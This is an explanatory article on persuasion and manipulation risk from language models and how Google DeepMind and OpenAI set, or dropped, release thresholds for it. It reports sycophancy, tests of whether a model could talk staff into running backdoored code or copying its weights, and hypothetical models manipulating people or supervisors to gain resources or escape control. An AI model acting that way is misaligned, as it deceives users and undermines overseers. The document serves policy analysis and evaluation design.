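# Persuasion risk and the release of language models: whether to delay, and how developers set thresholds

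## What persuasion risk and a release threshold are

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can change what people believe or do through conversation. Persuasion risk is the chance that this ability leads to harm. Several of the companies that build the most capable models have published rules for deciding when an ability is too dangerous to release without extra protection. These rules include release thresholds, which are stated conditions under which the developer must delay a model, restrict it or add safeguards. Thresholds for hacking and for help with biological weapons are well established, but developers disagree about whether persuasion should have one.

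### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Suppose a chatbot talks a saver into moving her retirement money into a bad fund. What to call this depends on how the chatbot did it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used vocabulary. It defines persuasion as influence on a belief or an action that the person could at least in theory resist. This includes rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and argument, and manipulation, which takes advantage of biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents the facts. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it works by threats or incentives that a person cannot realistically refuse. Exploitation, the unjust use of someone's circumstances, also falls outside it.

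A chatbot persuades the saver rationally if it lays out the fund's fees, its past returns and the chance of losing money, and then lets her think. It manipulates her if it plays on her fear of being poor in old age until she stops weighing the numbers. It deceives her if it invents a record of high returns, since deception is the type of manipulation that works by planting a false belief. It coerces her if it threatens to forward her private messages to her employer.

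Two years later, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, restated these distinctions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably and distinguish both from nudging, which changes how the options appear, for instance by ticking the risky fund in advance. El-Sayed and colleagues had listed default settings among the mechanisms by which a model persuades, so the classification has changed slightly even within one group of researchers. Intention is a bigger difference. The 2024 definition requires only that an output be likely to change someone's mind by degrading the quality of their decision, while the 2026 version describes manipulation as deliberate. A chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions because its training happened to reward flattery fits the older wording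 better than the newer one.

Real conversations mix these categories. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise but also shames the client about his body, and they concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, uses it more broadly, to include lying, flattery, steering people's attention and reshaping what they think everybody else believes, and excludes only crude threats and crude bribes. The broad sense is more practical for release decisions because it is much easier to test whether someone changed their mind than why.

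### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can harm a person in two ways. Process harm is the damage to her reasoning when a chatbot bypasses her judgement instead of informing it. Outcome harm is what she suffers as a result, such as losing money.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. If a chatbot frightens a saver into buying a fund that then doubles in value, the saver has suffered process harm but made money. A saver who hears an honest and complete case for a fund, agrees with it and loses everything in a crash has suffered only outcome harm. Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. Rational persuasion is not wrong in this way, though it can still end badly when neither side knows a crucial fact. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person persuaded,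 with good reasons, to feed a child a nutritious meal to which the child turns out to be allergic.

Google DeepMind's staff do not always separate manipulation from its outcome. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a company post that accompanied the study by Akbulut and colleagues, defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, so the definition requires a bad outcome. The study counts manipulation as harmful whether or not it succeeds.

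The distinction matters because, before release, a developer can read what a model writes but cannot track future users to see who loses money, and it cannot ethically cause volunteers serious harm in order to measure it. Outcomes also vary from person to person. Advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure process harm by counting manipulative tactics in the model's replies, and they use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The proxy is loose because it counts beneficial and harmful changes alike. In their investment experiment, the model argued for a risky fund with some participants and a stable fund with others, and moving a person towards either fund counted equally.

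### Three sources of harm

The most familiar danger is that people will misuse a model. A fraudster could use a chatbot to befriend savers and sell them a worthless fund, a government could use one to run an influence campaign abroad, and an extremist group could use one to recruit. In each case people intend the harm, and the model provides skilled, patient and very cheap labour.

Harm can also arise without anyone intending it. A saver tells her chatbot about a fund she has half decided to buy, and the chatbot, which has learned to agree because users like it, praises her judgement. This is sycophancy, in which a model fits its answers to the user's view whether or not that view is correct. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy, flattery and statements that suggest a relationship with the user among the features that build trust, and trust makes people more receptive to both good arguments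 and manipulation. Dependence is a related worry, since a person who turns to one chatbot for company every evening has fewer chances to hear a second opinion. A Virginia legislative study, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), traces such risks to the underlying technology and to design features like sycophancy. It concludes that policy should not separate products sold as "AI companions" from general chatbots that people use for companionship.

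A more speculative remaining source of harm is a model that persuades people in order to pursue its own aims. Such a model might talk savers into a fund because the fund pays for computers on which the model could run beyond its developer's reach. No human asked for this, and the model's replies might look helpful throughout. Linch argues that this kind of persuasion, if done better than the best human politicians and diplomats can do it, would be a key ability in many of the earliest ways AI systems could take power from people.

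A measure that works against one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, banning a fraudster's account does not help the saver whose chatbot agrees with everything she says. A fraudster can also still instruct a model to lie after it has been trained to flatter less.

### The choices open to a developer

Developers' release options range from keeping a model inside the company to publishing its weights, the files that contain everything the model learned in training. Much depends on the application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to a model automatically.

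| Choice | What it means for a model that can sell bad investments |
|---|---|
| No release | Only the developer's own staff use it. |
| Delay | Outsiders wait until the developer has finished more tests or better safeguards. |
| Access for a few | Trusted testers or vetted organisations use it, and a fraudster would have to get past the vetting. |
| Consumer product without an API | Anyone can chat with it, but the developer offers no channel for wiring it to software that messages thousands of savers. |
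| Release with safeguards | Anyone can use it, by chat or API. The model refuses to write investment scams, and the developer watches for misuse and bans accounts. |
| Open weights | Anyone can download it, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. The developer cannot take it back. |

Developers combine these options, and each has gaps. Withholding the API makes mass fraud harder but doesn't protect the flattered saver, who uses the consumer product. Keeping a model in-house stops outside fraudsters from using it, but staff still talk to it, which matters if the worry is a model with its own aims. Releasing the weights prevents most later corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, in its discussion of cyberattacks, that nobody can oversee people who run such a model offline.

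A delay is usually followed by another decision. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused work on a model named Astra after finding that it might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. This threshold concerned hacking, not persuasion, but the case shows how a threshold can lead a developer to delay a model without cancelling it.

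### The parts of a release threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the whole process in unusual detail, and each step can be applied to the bad-fund chatbot.

It begins with a harm scenario, a concrete story of how severe harm could come about. Suppose a criminal group uses the model to hold long private conversations with a million savers and empties their accounts. The developer then asks what ability the story requires. Google calls the answer a critical capability level, and defines it through the minimal set of abilities a model must have for the harm to follow. For the fund scenario this might be the ability to get a large share of ordinary savers to move large sums after a few conversations. Google compares the harm with what would happen without generative AI, since fraudsters managed well enough before chatbots. (Google does have a level for manipulation,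 which it labels exploratory.)

The next step is a test, and Akbulut and colleagues ran one close to the example. They told participants that they were trying out an investment platform and asked them to divide a hypothetical $1,000 (or a sum in pounds or rupees) between a stable fund and a risky one. Some participants then discussed the choice with a model instructed to promote one of the funds, while a control group read cards that favored the same fund. Everyone divided the money again and could then stake a small real bonus, $1 in the American version, on their final choice.

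The researchers report results as odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. In an invented example, 30 of 100 people who talked to the model stake the bonus, so their odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If 20 of 100 card readers do so, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. The actual study also found that people who talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to stake the bonus. The bonus was only a dollar, however, so the result may not apply to larger decisions, such as what to do with a pension.

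Because models improve between rounds of tests, a developer also needs an alert threshold, Google's term for a warning mark set somewhat below the dangerous level. A developer that considered an odds ratio of 4 dangerous might set its alert threshold at 3. Reaching the threshold does not by itself block a release, but Google must then examine the model more closely and draw up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the threshold, which leaves a good deal to the company's judgement.

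If the danger looks real, the developer mitigates it. It can monitor conversations, verify users, ban accounts, guard the weights against theft, and train the model to refuse requests for investment scams. It then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures. Google considers, among other things, how well the safeguards hold up, how widely it plans to release the model, and what rival models already offer. If another company's public chatbot sells bad funds equally well with weaker safeguards, releasing another such model may add little harm. For a model that has reached a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

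Someone must make the final decision to release a model. Google assigns it to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who sits on it. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. At both companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that wants to release the model.

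A developer need not be very sure that a model has reached the threshold for biological and chemical weapons before strengthening its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI and Anthropic switched on their stronger safeguards in 2025 without definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so because it could not rule the danger out. Both companies released the models with the safeguards in place.

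### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A threshold can be based on a model's ability to persuade or on its tendency to try, and a model can be high in one and low in the other. A threshold on ability would catch a chatbot that never promotes an investment fund until a fraudster instructs it to, but then does so very persuasively. Another chatbot might try clumsy scare tactics in ordinary conversations and convince hardly anyone, and a threshold on tendency would catch that one.

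Akbulut and colleagues measure both efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change compared with a control group, and propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, successful or not. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when it was instructed to use them. When the model was given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate, the figure was 8.8%. The model was still instructed to persuade in that case, so the result does not show how it treats a user who simply asks for advice. More frequent manipulation was also not consistently associated with greater efficacy, so a developer cannot infer how dangerous a model is from how often it uses manipulative tactics.

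The appropriate kind of threshold depends on the source of the harm. For misuse, ability matters most because the person misusing the model supplies the intention, and Google defines its misuse levels by what a model can do. Sycophancy is a matter of tendency, since agreeing with people takes no special skill. A model with its own aims would need both the ability and the inclination to cause harm, and Google considers inclination when it judges the risk that a model will undermine human control.

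### Four views on persuasion and release

Google DeepMind treats a strong enough ability to manipulate people as grounds for a release threshold, as it does the ability to help with a cyberattack. OpenAI removed persuasion from its threshold system in 2025 and relies on rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its models in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Others doubt that persuasion justifies holding a model back at all, and they can draw on Simon's argument that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. Linch thinks that many people in AI safety underrate the problem, and that humanity could lose control over AI systems with superhuman persuasion unless people do far more to limit and counteract it.

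## The case for a release threshold: Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google now applies the same kind of rule to manipulation that it applies to weapons and cyberattacks. The original framework dates from May 2024, and its entry in the AGORA policy database, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research as its subjects but does not mention manipulation. Google added a manipulation level in version 3.0, in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the level as a way to put the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice. The current text is version 3.1, from April 2026, which is the latest on Google DeepMind's own list of versions. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found nothing newer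 in late September.

### Why manipulation could be a severe risk

The manipulation level concerns people who use a model to do damage on a very large scale. The framework leaves most harms, such as a chatbot talking one saver into a bad fund, to Google's other policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains the reasoning. The company started from the process and outcome harms that El-Sayed and colleagues had described, and kept only the outcome harms because the framework deals with what a model's abilities can lead to. These harms include financial loss, physical and psychological injury, and damage to society such as the weakening of democracy. The company's experts then chose the areas in which they judged severe harm to be "least remote", which suggests that they did not think it was close.

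*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes similar dangers. Models are cheap to run, and in many domains they persuade people as well as humans do, or better. A terrorist group could use one to radicalise vulnerable people, and a political group could tailor messages to hundreds of thousands of social media users. In the researchers' tests of August 2025, safeguards did little to stop persuasion attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, though less often on plainly harmful ones.

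A model probably uses much the same conversational skill for rational persuasion and manipulation, so a developer cannot easily leave out the dangerous ability. Instead, the developer has to measure the skill and control how people use it.

The argument for doing this before release is that some options disappear afterwards. Safeguards take time to build, so Google sets its alert threshold early to allow for that. If the weights are stolen or leaked, anyone who obtains them can remove the safeguards. Manipulation may also be harder to notice than other misuse. A hospital soon finds out that hackers have shut down its computers, but people who have changed their minds under skilled pressure may believe they decided for themselves and so not complain.

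The rule imposes a fairly small burden when a model is not dangerous. Google tests the model, finds it below the level and releases it, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Someone can therefore support the threshold while doubting that any current model is near it.

### The wording of the level

Google calls the threshold "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)". A model reaches it when its manipulative abilities are strong enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in "identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur "over the course of interactions with the model" and result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

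Google does not define each of these phrases, but most have a natural reading. A systematic change is one that the model can produce repeatedly with different people, so a single case would not count. A substantial change is a large one. Because the definition joins beliefs and behavior with "and", a model would not meet it by making savers think slightly better of a risky fund if none of them moved any money.

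The contexts are "identified" because Google chooses them in advance. It has tested areas such as finance and health, and King reports that a model's success in one area did not predict its success in another. This is a good reason to test specific situations instead of a general ability to manipulate. It also means that the tests can miss manipulation in a context nobody has thought of. Google does not list the chosen contexts in the framework.

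"Expected harm" is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. To use invented figures, suppose that without generative AI, a fraud ring has a 2% chance each year of pulling off a scheme that costs savers $5 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the chance to 6%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the additional expected harm is $200 million. A model can therefore add a lot of expected harm even if the disaster remains unlikely. Google does not say what amount would be severe.

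Google measures "additional" against a world without generative AI. This baseline doesn't change as models improve, so the comparison includes the combined effect of many small steps. If Google compared each new Gemini only with the one before it, those steps could produce a very manipulative model without any single version adding much.

### How a model goes through the process

When a new model is more capable than anything Google has released, Google carries out a critical capability assessment before first releasing it to anyone outside the company. The assessment consists mainly of "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around the harm scenarios. Testers try to give the model the extra tools and computing time that outsiders would probably add. For manipulation, Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy, because the level concerns misuse.

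Google may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if it judges the residual risk acceptable. It may do so even for a model that has reached a critical level, although it then needs a safety case.

Later versions of a model get a lighter check. Google looks at features such as size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and repeats the full assessment only if the new version has gained abilities that could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes one of these lighter checks. The company had already found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no critical level. It saw no material increase in the relevant abilities of Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it concluded that this model was unlikely to reach one either. The only additional tests the card describes concerned cyberattacks,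 where earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the alert threshold. After this lighter check, Gemini 3.5 Flash was released very widely, through the Gemini app and Google Search.

If the new model crosses the alert threshold for manipulation, Google draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. The evidence may be unclear at this point. The report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a cautious rule for such cases: if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it adds mitigations accordingly. It could not rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons until further analysis put the model below the level. Google did not write the rule into version 3.1 as a general rule for misuse.

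If the model reaches the manipulation level, Google develops safeguards and tests them by attacking them itself. It might measure how often the model refuses manipulative tasks and how easily a determined user can trick it into complying. It then estimates the residual risk. Besides the scale of the release and the abilities of rival models, it can consider how likely people are to misuse the model, what would happen if they got past the safeguards, whether the model might become more capable after the assessment, and how often similar misuse has happened before.

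Google must also write a safety case, and the release goes ahead only if its governance body finds the residual risk acceptable. Google may reassess the risk after release, for instance when it learns of an incident, and the governance body reviews any material change to the safety case.

### What would stop a release

A model can reach the manipulation level and still be released. Under Google's rules, the release stops if the governance body finds that the safeguards leave too much risk or that the safety case is unconvincing. Before the body decides, Google can keep improving the safeguards or propose a smaller release.

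The weights must also be secure enough. Google can satisfy this condition by meeting the security level it recommends, by judging its existing security adequate (for instance, because it matches what other developers apply to similar models), or by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The last option is hard to reconcile with the rest of the process, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards that Google tested.

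Google does not put a number on acceptable risk. It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it wants mitigations to balance safety with innovation. So it matters who makes the judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version by a member of the research organisation GovAI, found the governance section thin. Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also wanted firmer commitments on outside experts, whom Google involves "as needed". If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the authorities but does not give them a veto.

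In September 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a limited group because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Why the framework recommends only security level 2+

RAND, an American research organisation, has drawn up a scale of security levels for protecting model weights. Google's level 2+ is RAND's level 2 plus measures against dishonest employees and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include background checks, teams that specialise in insider threats, and staff who look for intruders around the clock. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities.

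Google gives two reasons for not asking for stronger security in the case of manipulation: the harm would develop relatively slowly, and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. Google does not list these defences, but they might include banks delaying suspicious transfers, journalists exposing influence campaigns, and people learning to distrust certain kinds of messages. Stronger security would slow down research, and Google does not think the extra protection would justify that.

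Google also recommends level 2+ for CBRN weapons, but for a different reason. It thinks that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons lack the means to steal a well-guarded model. This argument does not apply to manipulation, because governments are among the most likely organisers of influence campaigns, and some of them have very capable hackers. A foreign intelligence service might well want a highly manipulative model, but Google describes the purpose of level 2+ as protection "against non-state actors and insider threats".

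The point about slow harm is reasonable, since a fraud that unfolds over months gives banks and police time to react if somebody notices it. Google uses the point only to decide how much to spend on guarding the weights. A slow harm can still be severe, so the point is not enough to support a sceptic's broader argument that society can adapt to manipulative models without any release threshold.

### What changed between versions 3.0 and 3.1

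Google kept the definition of the manipulation level when it revised the framework in April 2026, but changed many of the related rules.

| Rule | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended security for manipulation | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| A model crosses an alert threshold but is far from the critical level | Google may add further assessments | Google may move the alert threshold |
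| Release to a few trusted testers | No stated exception | Google may skip the assessment if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Safety case | The assessment of safeguards takes this form | It supplements a residual risk assessment |
| Lower "tracked" levels | None | One for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to evade oversight |

The revision is stricter in some places and looser in others. Under Google's 2025 text, a model at a critical level was acceptable if, "for example", safeguards had brought the risk down far enough. The 2026 text drops "for example", which makes that reduction in risk a condition. But Google wrote in 2025 that its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk, and the 2026 text drops "reliably". Google may also now move an alert threshold, which is a weaker response than more testing, but only if it judges the risk acceptable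 and the critical level distant.

The higher security level does not seem to reflect new evidence about manipulation. Google raised the level for manipulation, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons together, and did not change its stated reasons for the manipulation recommendation.

### Weak points in the definition

The definition's most obvious weakness is that it contains no number. Suppose an experiment shows that a chatbot gets a third more people to move their savings than a leaflet does. Two reviewers could agree on this result and still disagree about whether the change is "substantial". The other critical levels have no numbers either, but some describe something people could recognise. A company can tell, more or less, whether a model could replace one of its research teams at a similar cost. The GovAI reviewer complains that Google does not explain how "severe" harm differs from "significant"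 harm in the rules on CBRN weapons, and the manipulation level also depends on the word "severe".

The phrase about interactions with the model narrows the level further. If a government had a model write a million articles, their readers would never interact with it. King describes the level as covering "direct human-AI interactions", which supports this reading. Fake social media accounts are harder to classify, because when a model runs an account and answers replies, people are talking to it without knowing. Google could defend the focus on conversation by pointing out that propagandists mass-produced text long before generative AI, while no one could afford a patient private conversation with each of a million people. But cheaper and better propaganda could also do severe harm, and a test of conversations might miss it.

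Google also defines manipulation risk as misuse, which leaves out sycophancy and models that manipulate people for their own ends. It covers models with their own aims separately, and the level it tracks there depends on whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. A model might be poor at hiding its actions but very good at persuading its supervisors to allow them.

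The rules for internal use have a similar gap. For misuse levels, Google requires deployment mitigations only when it releases a model outside the company, so its own staff could use and keep developing a highly manipulative model without them. Google says background checks and access restrictions already deal with insider misuse. That makes sense if the danger is a criminal customer, but those controls offer little protection to employees whom the model itself might manipulate. For models that can speed up or automate AI research, Google also requires mitigations in high-risk internal uses.

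Finally, manipulation has no tracked level. For CBRN weapons, the tracked level covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, and Google must assess and reduce that risk. The framework would create no such duty for a comparably serious wave of chatbot fraud, although Google's other policies could still apply. An early, lower threshold would be especially useful for manipulation because it can do its damage through many small cases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the same division, assessing CBRN weapons at both levels but manipulation only at the critical level. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but none on manipulation.

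### Google's reply that the research is young

Google anticipates some of this criticism in a note beside the level. It calls research into manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and warns that Google may substantially change both the level and how it is assessed. Google may also add tracked levels for other risks as it learns more about the threats. According to King, Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation where the stakes are higher, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video, images and models that can act on their own.

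This is a good answer to the complaint about numbers, because nobody knows how a result from an online experiment translates into harm across a country, and a figure chosen today would be close to arbitrary. It is a weaker answer to the complaints about coverage, because Google doesn't need another experiment to decide whether its rule should apply to mass-produced propaganda or to its own employees' use of a model.

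The framework's text does not support treating the manipulation level as optional, even though Google calls it "exploratory". Version 3.0 also had exploratory levels for models that might escape human control, which Google described as illustrative and without explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google made no such exemption for manipulation in that version or the next. As written, the framework would require a safety case and approval before the public release of a model that reached the manipulation level, just as it would for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

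## The case for usage rules instead: OpenAI's removal of its persuasion threshold

When Google added its manipulation level in September 2025, OpenAI had already dropped its own persuasion threshold after sixteen months. OpenAI now relies on usage rules and on investigators who look for people breaking them. The case for this approach is that a persuasive model's harm depends mostly on how someone uses it, including who receives the messages, how often, and whether they come to rely on the sender. A developer can see little of that before release.

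### The persuasion category of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and models that act on their own. The category covered both finished texts and conversations, and it included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets). Around the same time, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

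OpenAI graded models by comparing them with human persuaders, and its reasoning was largely about cost. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people so much work, such as holding a long doorstep conversation or producing a polished podcast. A model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level for almost nothing, so even a model of average persuasiveness could matter.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
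|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little effect. |
| Medium | Like typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a chat with a random person | The model works like a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns and scams. |
| High | Like "a country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections. |
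| Critical | Strong enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets. |

These comparisons are easier to picture than Google's "systematically and substantially", but they leave a wide gap between medium and high. OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent", though the phrase suggests a national political leader or the founder of a mass movement. A model as persuasive as an excellent salesman or a professional campaigner would fall between the two levels, and OpenAI gave no rule for deciding which one applied. It did admit that its levels were speculative.

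OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The tests without safeguards would use prompts and training chosen to show the model at its most dangerous. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below in every category, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below.

One of OpenAI's two worked examples of the rule concerns persuasion. In it, the team that runs the tests reports that a newly trained model has reached high risk, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, accepts the evidence. OpenAI must then hold the model back until safeguards reduce the risk to medium. It must also protect the weights against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. Leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. An outside auditor confirms the medium rating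 before release, if OpenAI can find a qualified one.

OpenAI's former rule was in some respects stricter than Google's current one. Foreign disinformation groups may well have a government behind them, and Google's level 2+ is not aimed at state attackers. OpenAI would also have stopped developing a model that stayed at critical, even if nobody outside the company could use it.

### How OpenAI tested persuasion

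Most of the persuasion tests that OpenAI sketched in 2023 involved real people. Volunteers would talk at length with a digital "friend", who was either a model or a human, and researchers would compare how much each changed the volunteers' political beliefs. Other tests would count how many people gave to charity, installed a browser extension or typed their password into a fake login page. Some would test whether a model could persuade OpenAI's own employees to run code with a hidden back door or copy the model's weights somewhere else.

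OpenAI ran experiments on people for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and described them in the model's system card in August 2024. The model's political articles were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve cases, and OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from the model's text as just above the threshold for medium. OpenAI tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. Conversations with the model had about 65% as much effect on opinions as conversations with a human, and a week later the effect was close to zero. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low.

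By February 2025 OpenAI was using cheaper tests. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes three of them. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes long reports, and it ran on an early version of the o3 model.

The ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had models write replies to existing posts. It then collected 3,000 ratings from human evaluators, who rated these replies and persuasive human replies from the forum on a scale of 1 to 5. A model's score is the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model is rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. A score of 50% would mean that the model was about as persuasive as the people on the forum. Deep research and the other models all scored roughly 80% to 90%. OpenAI reserved the description "far better than humans"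 for scores above 95%, which no model reached.

MakeMePay is a game between two models in which one plays a con artist trying to get a payment. The other, always GPT-4o, plays a person who has just received $100 and been instructed to be rational about it. Over 1,000 conversations, OpenAI counts how often the con artist gets any money and what share of the total it extracts. As the con artist, deep research got a payment 36% of the time.

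In MakeMeSay, one model, the manipulator, tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without arousing suspicion. The manipulator may not say the word first, and it loses if GPT-4o never says the word or can name it when told about the game afterwards. The small model o3-mini won 62% of its games. Deep research won only 24%, fewer than GPT-4o did as the manipulator.

OpenAI rated deep research medium for persuasion, but these scores are weak evidence about what the model could do to people. In both games the target is a language model with nothing at stake, and a trick that works on GPT-4o may not work on a person. ChangeMyView uses human judges, but they rate arguments addressed to somebody else, so a judge can give an argument 5 out of 5 without changing her own opinion. The forum scores also show a gap in OpenAI's scale. A model that beats forum members at least 80%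 of the time is well above "typical", but the scale gives no way to tell whether it is close to high.

OpenAI also considered factors other than skill in its rating, pointing out that deep research was slow and expensive and had usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would choose another model. That was a sensible judgement about the product, but it would be reassuring only until a similar model became cheap.

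Safety training did little in these tests. OpenAI said it gave no separate scores for a version without safeguards because the model didn't refuse the tasks even with them. The released version would play a con artist when asked. If a later model had been rated high, OpenAI would have needed stronger safeguards than its existing refusals to lower the rating to medium.

OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that the tests missed a lot. It wrote that real persuasion also depends on how someone personalises messages, distributes them and presents them over time, and that the influence operations it had caught often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. It said it was reconsidering its approach, and it kept the model out of its API for the time being.

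### Why OpenAI removed the category

Seven weeks later, on April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It now tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet all five conditions and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it did not explain which condition persuasion fails.

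A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal chain from the model to severe harm. Persuasion seems to meet this criterion, because OpenAI itself described such chains in 2023 when it wrote about swinging elections and controlling nation-states. The fraud scenario from the discussion of Google's level would also meet it.

The severity criterion is harder for persuasion to meet. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that took $10,000 from each of 20 million savers would qualify, with losses of $200 billion, but that would be an enormous fraud. A manipulated election would not count unless it led to deaths or losses on that scale. OpenAI may well have had this in mind. But its 2023 definition of catastrophic risk was very similar (hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, or the severe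 harm or death of "many individuals"), and at that time it considered persuasion a potential catastrophe.

An outcome is net new only if it was out of reach with the tools of 2021. Propaganda and fraud are ancient, which counts against classing persuasion as a net new risk. But OpenAI's wording takes scale and cost into account, so cheap private conversations on a mass scale could qualify. A model at the old critical level, able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, would qualify under any interpretation.

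Measurability is the criterion that persuasion meets least well. OpenAI wants tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and a game in which GPT-4o gives away imaginary money doesn't do that. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also thought that developers would find persuasion hard to evaluate before release. The researcher considered it a vaguer risk than a chemical attack or a cyberattack, and thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it.

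Finally, the harm must be immediate or irreparable. Much of the damage from persuasion builds up slowly. If OpenAI notices that a fraud ring has been targeting savers for three weeks, it can ban the accounts before most of the savers pay. But some of the damage is permanent, since countries rarely rerun elections and stolen pensions are often never recovered.

So OpenAI has a respectable argument on measurement and a partial one on severity and speed. These are better reasons for saying that persuasion was not ready for a release threshold in 2025 than for dropping it from the framework altogether, because in the same document OpenAI created "research categories" for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five conditions. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for these abilities. It included nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves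 in the research categories, but not persuasion.

### The argument that society has to solve it

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This is a good reason, because if OpenAI alone made its models less persuasive, a propagandist could switch to another company's. A bank that delays suspicious transfers protects savers from fraud committed with any company's model or without one, and an election law binds a campaign whichever chatbot it uses.

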